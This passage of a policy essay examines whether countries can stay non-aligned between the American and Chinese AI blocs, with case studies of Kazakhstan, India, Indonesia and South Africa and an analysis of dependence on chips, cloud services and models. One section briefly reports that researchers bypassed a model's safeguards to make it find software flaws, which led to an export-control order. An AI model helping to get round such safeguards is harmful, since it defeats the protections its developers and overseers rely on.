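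By October the State Department was making the argument openly. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes it as saying that countries cannot be "trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives" that promote a competing vision of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. This wording is looser than the draft's, which ruled out membership itself. A government could argue that attending WAICO's meetings is not substantive engagement, and American officials could accept or reject that case by case.

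China's stated position is the reverse. On 19 August the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China "firmly opposes taking sides and camp-based confrontation" over AI and that every country may choose its own partners. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances", according to the version of the story in The Jerusalem Post. Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, attributes the contrast to Beijing's need to win over third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. China gives up little at this stage by accepting partners that also work with the United States, but this does not guarantee those partners access to its technology. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

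### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to bring his country into Pax Silica. *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (Kemelova, 2026) reported the accession on 29 June. About three weeks after the visit, Madiyev signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai.

The government expects Pax Silica to bring technological partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains, and it hopes WAICO will give it a voice in setting standards. Staying out of WAICO would also have set the country apart from its neighbours, since Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan all signed in July. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging", but also called the country's position "very precarious".

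In late October, more than two months after Reuters reported the draft letter, the Associated Press still described Kazakhstan as part of both groups. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence is weak evidence that it was punished.

Under the 1961 criteria, Kazakhstan's membership of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, would be a bigger problem than either AI group. Kazakhstan could argue that the underlying treaty dates from 1992, after the Cold War, and so was not "concluded in the context of great power conflicts". The organisers of the Belgrade conference accepted similar arguments from Ethiopia and Morocco. A strict reading would still exclude Kazakhstan, which is an observer rather than a member of today's Movement. This problem is unrelated to AI, where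 Kazakhstan has balanced the two powers more evenly than the other three countries considered here.

### India

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026 at the New Delhi AI summit, where it was presenting itself as a voice for the Global South. It signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, which puts it among the ten most committed members. It has not joined WAICO.

India's case for signing Pax Silica rests largely on access to chips. Much of the Indian press presented it as a semiconductor agreement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), although the State Department had consistently described it as more about AI. India is probably absent from WAICO mainly because of its rivalry with China. Their soldiers fought on their unsettled border as recently as December 2022, and the two countries compete for influence among the same developing countries.

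India weakened its claim to offer an alternative to both powers when it joined one power's group in February, at the event meant to advertise that alternative. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers call Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. No African state had joined by August, so if insiders did this, the countries cut off would include many that India hopes to represent. India's partners have not followed its lead. Tanzania and Laos, two of the countries adopting its digital systems, have signed the WAICO treaty.

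India can still share its identity and payment systems, whatever it has signed with Washington, and the chips it hopes to obtain could make its own models more useful to others. But the working groups set up in November may matter more. If they lead to common rules on transferring sensitive technology, India might have to refuse its partners things it now offers them.

India would meet the 1961 criteria for non-alignment. It was a founder of the Movement, belongs to no military alliance and hosts no foreign bases. Its agreement with the United States to use each other's bases for supplies and refuelling could raise a question under the fourth criterion, but the agreement does not oblige either side to fight. India's promise to guard technology jointly with one great power against its rival now does more than any other commitment to place it on one side, but the criteria do not cover such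 promises.

### Indonesia

Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the WAICO treaty on 16 July. Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica, but it does not regard the choice as final. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said at a University of Hong Kong business school event that Indonesia should be able to "be part of both" and "choose the best system". Under the State Department's October position, Indonesia would have to give up, at a minimum, any substantive role in WAICO to become a trusted partner in Pax Silica.

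Indonesia easily meets the 1961 Belgrade criteria, since it helped found the Movement, belongs to no military alliance and hosts no foreign bases. But Pangestu's position is closer to Bandung than to Belgrade. At Bandung, allies of both camps could jointly ask for access to the great powers' nuclear technology. The Belgrade criteria were no help to a country that wanted to join both sides. They also take no account of Indonesia's nickel and copper, its main reason to expect both AI blocs to want it.

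### South Africa

Malatsi says South Africa "is not choosing sides" and describes its policy as neutrality, but the country is a founding member of WAICO. When TechCentral asked him about Pax Silica in August, he would not confirm that South Africa had been approached and said the government would consider an invitation on its merits "should we be approached". South Africa was not among the 35 countries that signed the June statement, so the draft letter was not addressed to it.

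South Africa has therefore not had to turn down an American offer, and its neutrality is so far untested. Other African states are in much the same position. About ten of WAICO's first 29 members are African, and these governments may have joined one group and not the other more because of who invited them than because of a considered judgment about the two powers. Malatsi argues that neutrality lets South Africa approach every offer "free from geopolitical barriers". TechCentral sees a risk that investment, chip allocations and mineral-processing deals will go to members of Pax Silica instead.

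Like India and Indonesia, South Africa would count as non-aligned under the 1961 criteria. It has no military alliance with a great power. Its naval exercises with Russia and China have drawn American criticism, but the criteria concern treaties and bases, not exercises.

A member of the American group and two members of the Chinese one thus meet the criteria, while Kazakhstan, which joined both, is the hardest case. Extending the criteria to AI groupings formed "in the context of great power conflicts" would not help much, because all four countries would probably fail, Kazakhstan on two counts, and so would some sixty other governments. A narrower test would be whether a government has promised to exclude the other side's technology. All four would pass for now because their commitments are loose, though India could fail if the November working groups agree on controls.

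### Whether swing countries gain from the rivalry

Chan argues that China's need for partners gives power to "swing countries", which both sides want but can't take for granted. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, who advised the US commerce secretary on technology, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, as more governments call for AI sovereignty. The article also describes the Trump administration's efforts to bring allies over to American AI. A government that could plausibly use Chinese models therefore has something to bargain with in Washington.

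Others think countries are losing the freedom to choose. Experts cited by the Associated Press expect that countries may eventually have to pick one bloc. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* presents Kazakhstan as the first country to face this pressure. The Aswan dam is a warning, since Washington withdrew its offer to fund it after Nasser had spent months haggling over the terms.

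Kazakhstan's investment figures are little evidence of whether joining both groups improved its terms. This year it signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip designer Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion, but that was before Kazakhstan joined either group. The figures show that both sides already wanted its minerals and cheap electricity.

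South-East Asian countries might do better by bargaining together. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) argues that the regional association can keep its options open but needs to get organised first. Singapore has already helped found Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei have signed up to WAICO. Opinion can differ within countries too. In August, protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila. With its members divided, ASEAN would struggle to make a joint threat to take its business elsewhere.

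In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) contrasts the American offer of investment access and shared controls with China's offer of models that anyone can download. The United States can deny investment to a country that joins WAICO, but countries can download Chinese models without joining, and China cannot take those models back. American pressure could therefore deter countries from joining the Chinese organisation without doing much to stop them using Chinese models. Saudi Arabia already combines products from both sides. In September, its AI company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips.

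Countries also differ in how much leverage they have. Kazakhstan and Indonesia have minerals that both powers need. Togo and Dominica, which signed the WAICO treaty in July, have much less to offer Washington, so they have less reason to expect a competing bid.

Singapore would be a harder case for Washington than any of these. It signed both the first Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration, and Anthropic is opening an office there. Its government told the Associated Press in October that it was considering joining WAICO. If it does, American officials will have to either exclude a founding partner or accept that a trusted partner can belong to both blocs.

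## Whether Cold War non-alignment carries over to chips, cloud and models

India could build three steel plants with three foreign partners because each of them could supply a complete plant and wanted the contract. Writers who expect AI buyers to gain from rivalry in the same way rely on three premises:

1. Two rival suppliers offer substitutes for each other.
2. The buyer can switch between them, or credibly threaten to.
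3. The buyer has something that the suppliers want.

Whether suppliers are interchangeable, and how easily a buyer can switch, depends on the layer of the AI stack.

### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run advanced models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites a count in which Nvidia alone supplied the processors for 52 per cent of the AI infrastructure projects tracked worldwide. India's public computing pool had 38,000 processors in early 2026, all from American firms.

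American export controls also cover chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which includes nearly all advanced chips. Washington has barred exports of the best ones to China since 2022. In October 2023 it began requiring licences for exports to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. The Biden administration then wrote worldwide limits, known as the AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind.

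Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Its leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's B200. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026, while Nvidia sells several million processors a year. Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy Nvidia's best products, want most of Huawei's output. A foreign government can therefore get some Huawei chips, but American officials know it could hardly move a national AI programme onto them at short notice.

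Buying from a third country does not necessarily avoid dependence on American suppliers. In February 2026 the Emirati group G42 agreed to help build a large supercomputer in India, with Emirati money and under Indian data rules. The processors will come from Cerebras, an American company.

### Cloud services

Buyers have more choice in cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held a little over 60 per cent of the world market in late 2025, but Alibaba, Huawei and many regional companies also offer good storage and ordinary computing. Every provider is subject to some government's law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American provider to hand over data it stores abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Both obligations still apply when the data centre is in the buyer's own country.

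Switching cloud providers is slow because a government department has to rewrite software that depends on its current provider's databases, security settings and identity checks. This can take a year or more and is the expensive part of the move. Copying the data is usually cheap, at under $100 a terabyte on the large providers' ordinary price lists. A threat to leave is believable only if the department has already done some of the rewriting.

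In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft, which restored the services about a week after suspending them. Email is easy to replace, but if Nayara had run its refinery controls or accounts on Microsoft's cloud, a week would have been far too short to move them.

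### Models

Models are the easiest layer to switch. Most applications simply exchange text with a model, so engineers can often connect a different one in days, though they then have to retest the application on the actual work. American developers offer the strongest closed models, and several of them compete on price and quality. However, they are all subject to the same government, so a ministry with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI is still exposed to that government's decisions.

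The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but running one takes a lot of hardware. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, fills about a terabyte of memory, so it needs at least six of Nvidia's 192-gigabyte chips just to load. One ministry can afford that, but serving a whole population takes many such machines. The downloaded model also becomes outdated, and its owner depends on the developer, or on skilled engineers at home, for corrections and better versions.

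### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners who used it to find and fix software weaknesses. On 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to LBC, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

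The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies its likely basis as a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale.

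Officials were worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified a recall. The company later tested weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied foreigners little they could not get elsewhere, at least on that task.

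On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserving the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement". In the same period OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so a customer who switched to OpenAI would not have got its newest model either.

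Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, so García Herrero and Dutta overstated the damage when they wrote in ThePrint that people in more than a hundred countries had lost tools "many had built their work around". Anthropic's earlier models and its competitors' models stayed available, and most users abroad lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. The order also stopped Americans from using it, and it was not a punishment for any country's foreign policy. But it showed that Washington can withdraw a closed model from every foreign customer, including those in allied countries, within hours and without notice or a hearing.

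### China's controls

China's government has been slower to use its powers over AI companies. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its founders began in China in 2022 and moved the company to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in a single sentence. The law firm O’Melveny notes that the agency referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a legal entity, apparently to reach the Chinese business behind the Singaporean company.

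Separating Manus from Meta took about four months. ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August, Manus told certain users it would delete anything they had created since 29 December and gave them until the 23rd to make copies. The service kept running, so a government that had picked Manus as a neutral Singaporean supplier would have kept its agent but learned that Beijing could still decide who owned the company.

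The draft export rules of 16 October 2026 could affect foreign users more directly. They cover 23 AI technologies, including overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exclude access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as well as technology that developers have already made public. Models of two trillion parameters or more could need a licence. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as larger than this. Exports of large models trained on core national data would be banned.

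If Beijing adopts the draft, a foreign ministry could use a restricted Chinese model on Chinese servers without a licence, but the Chinese developer would need one to install the model in the ministry's own data centre. This favours hosted access, which is easier to cut off. Open-source releases, however, would get nearly automatic licences. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a 上游新闻 commentary favourable to the rules, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the interim procedure, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. It also describes easier terms for technology shared among members of WAICO. Those terms could make membership affect what a country can obtain, which it has not done so far.

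The public comment period closed on 15 November. Even in their strictest form, the rules would not affect copies already on foreign machines. But they would give officials a say over the next generation of models, and a government can stop issuing even "automatic" licences.

### Two Cold War cut-offs

India had faced this kind of control before. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law barring fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. After two years of argument, the Senate narrowly let a last shipment through in September 1980. In 1982 France agreed to take over the supply, with Washington's consent. The reactors kept running in the meantime, partly because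 the operators stretched out their fuel.

India's Tarapur reactors had a thirty-year fuel contract, but a later American law overrode it. India had time to look for another supplier because reactor fuel lasts for years and the dispute went through Congress in public. The replacement fuel came from an American ally, so the reactors did not depend on superpower rivalry to keep running.

The 1980s dispute over a supercomputer is closer to the present one over chips. India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, one of the most powerful American machines, which could forecast monsoons but could also help design weapons. In 1987 Washington offered a smaller model, for weather forecasting only and under supervision. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable to sell, so India had no rival offer to bargain with and accepted. It also set up a national centre for advanced computing in 1988, which produced a parallel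 computer called PARAM 8000 in 1991. India had built its own machine in about three years, but it still imported the British-designed processors, just as it imports the processors in its AI computing pool today.

García Herrero and Dutta regard dependence on foreign models as riskier than dependence on chips, because chip controls take months to have an effect and a model can disappear at once. They are right about the speed, but models have been easier to replace. Users who lost Fable 5 could turn to another model the same evening, while India waited two years for French fuel and three for its own supercomputer. A chip embargo would resemble the Cray case, in that the harm would come slowly and take much longer to repair. The worst outcome for most countries would be an order covering all advanced American models at once, which has not happened.

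### A health ministry's options

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to summarise patient records and draft advice for rural clinics. It could rent an American closed model or run a Chinese open-weight model in its own data centre, on Nvidia or Huawei chips.

| Set-up | What Washington could stop | What Beijing could stop |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model | All access, within hours | Nothing directly |
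| Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips | New chips, spare parts and software updates; the service would decline over months or years | Later versions of the model, from the next release |
| Chinese open-weight model on Huawei chips | Little of the supply, but it could penalise the ministry or its contractors within weeks or months | New chips, spare parts, updates and later models; the service would decline over months or years |

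With either open-weight option, the clinics would still have a working system after a cut-off, but only if the ministry owns the chips. If it rents Nvidia chips from an American cloud company, the US government can stop the service as quickly as it stopped Fable 5, whoever made the model.

Huawei chips do not put the ministry beyond the reach of American law either. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips without authorisation could breach American export rules, even outside the United States, because the company had probably used American technology to make them. A ministry with no American business might ignore the warning, but its banks and hospital suppliers might feel bound to heed it.

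Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, combines a Chinese model with American chips on a much larger scale, and Saudi Arabia hosts both Google and Huawei cloud centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to Humain of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips or their equivalent, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

China cannot take back the model, so the United States has more leverage over this stack. American officials could also use the chip licences to demand changes elsewhere in it. The United Arab Emirates has already faced American pressure to choose between suppliers. According to Joshi, it worked with both American and Chinese companies until 2023, when the Biden administration restricted chip exports to it because of its Chinese ties. It then reduced its use of Chinese technology and adopted security standards closer to America's.

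### What buyers can offer in return

The Emirates have reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and they host American supercomputers and invest in American firms. Joshi argues that this has given them more reliable access to advanced technology. Their money and electricity give them leverage because AI companies need large amounts of both, and few countries have as much to spare. But the Emirates used this leverage to improve their position as an American partner rather than to stay equally close to both powers.

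South Africa's minerals are harder to use as leverage. The country mines about 70 per cent of the world's new platinum, more than a third of its manganese, and most of its ruthenium, a metal used in hard disks. Yet when the United States put a 30 per cent tariff on South African goods in August 2025, it exempted platinum, manganese and chrome while taxing cars and citrus fruit, so it kept its access to the minerals without making a concession. To gain leverage, Pretoria would have to restrict exports that support its own mines and jobs, and buyers would look for other sources or draw on stocks. China had more success that year with rare earths, because it refines most of the world's supply and could bear to stop selling for a while.

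South Africa has little power to spare for data centres, having had scheduled power cuts on most days in 2023. It has more to offer technology companies as a customer than as a source of energy. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei all run cloud centres there, so officials can invite competing bids for government contracts. But the country makes up well under one per cent of the world economy, and no supplier would change its global terms to keep it as a customer. Buying jointly with its neighbours would give it more bargaining power.

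Developers want medical records and speech in local languages, which are scarcer than general internet text. But this data is easy to copy, so a government that hands over a dataset loses most of its leverage, just as a developer does when it publishes a model's parameters. The government is better off keeping the data in the country and letting companies train on it under supervision, for a limited time and in return for something specific, such as computing time for local universities.

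### Whether partial independence is enough

Supporters of digital non-alignment can accept most of this and reply that no country needs to own the whole stack. Joshi calls the realistic aim "managed interdependence", and García Herrero and Dutta compare it to how India spreads its energy purchases among suppliers. On this view, a country is safe enough if no single supplier can stop its essential services.

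That is a more sensible standard than self-sufficiency, but mixing suppliers alone does not meet it. Suppose each of two suppliers independently has a one-in-ten chance of cutting a country off over some period. A service that needs both has a 19 per cent chance of being interrupted (1 − 0.9²), while one that can run on either has a 1 per cent chance (0.1²). India's steel plants were of the second kind. A Chinese model on American chips is closer to the first, although the country can keep using a model it already has, which removes much of the Chinese risk.

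To get the lower figure, the health ministry would need a second complete system, perhaps a smaller open-weight model on chips it already owns, and staff who practise switching to it. The extra cost is modest if the backup only handles urgent cases, but it would be much higher for a whole government. A poor country might reasonably spend the money on nurses instead and accept the risk.

A weaker backup is also no use for work that depends on having the best model. A clinic can manage for three weeks with last year's model, but a bank may be unable to use it to defend its software against attackers who have this year's. When Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on 30 June, a group of American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 for such defensive work, but the company was still negotiating with the government over access for its partners abroad.
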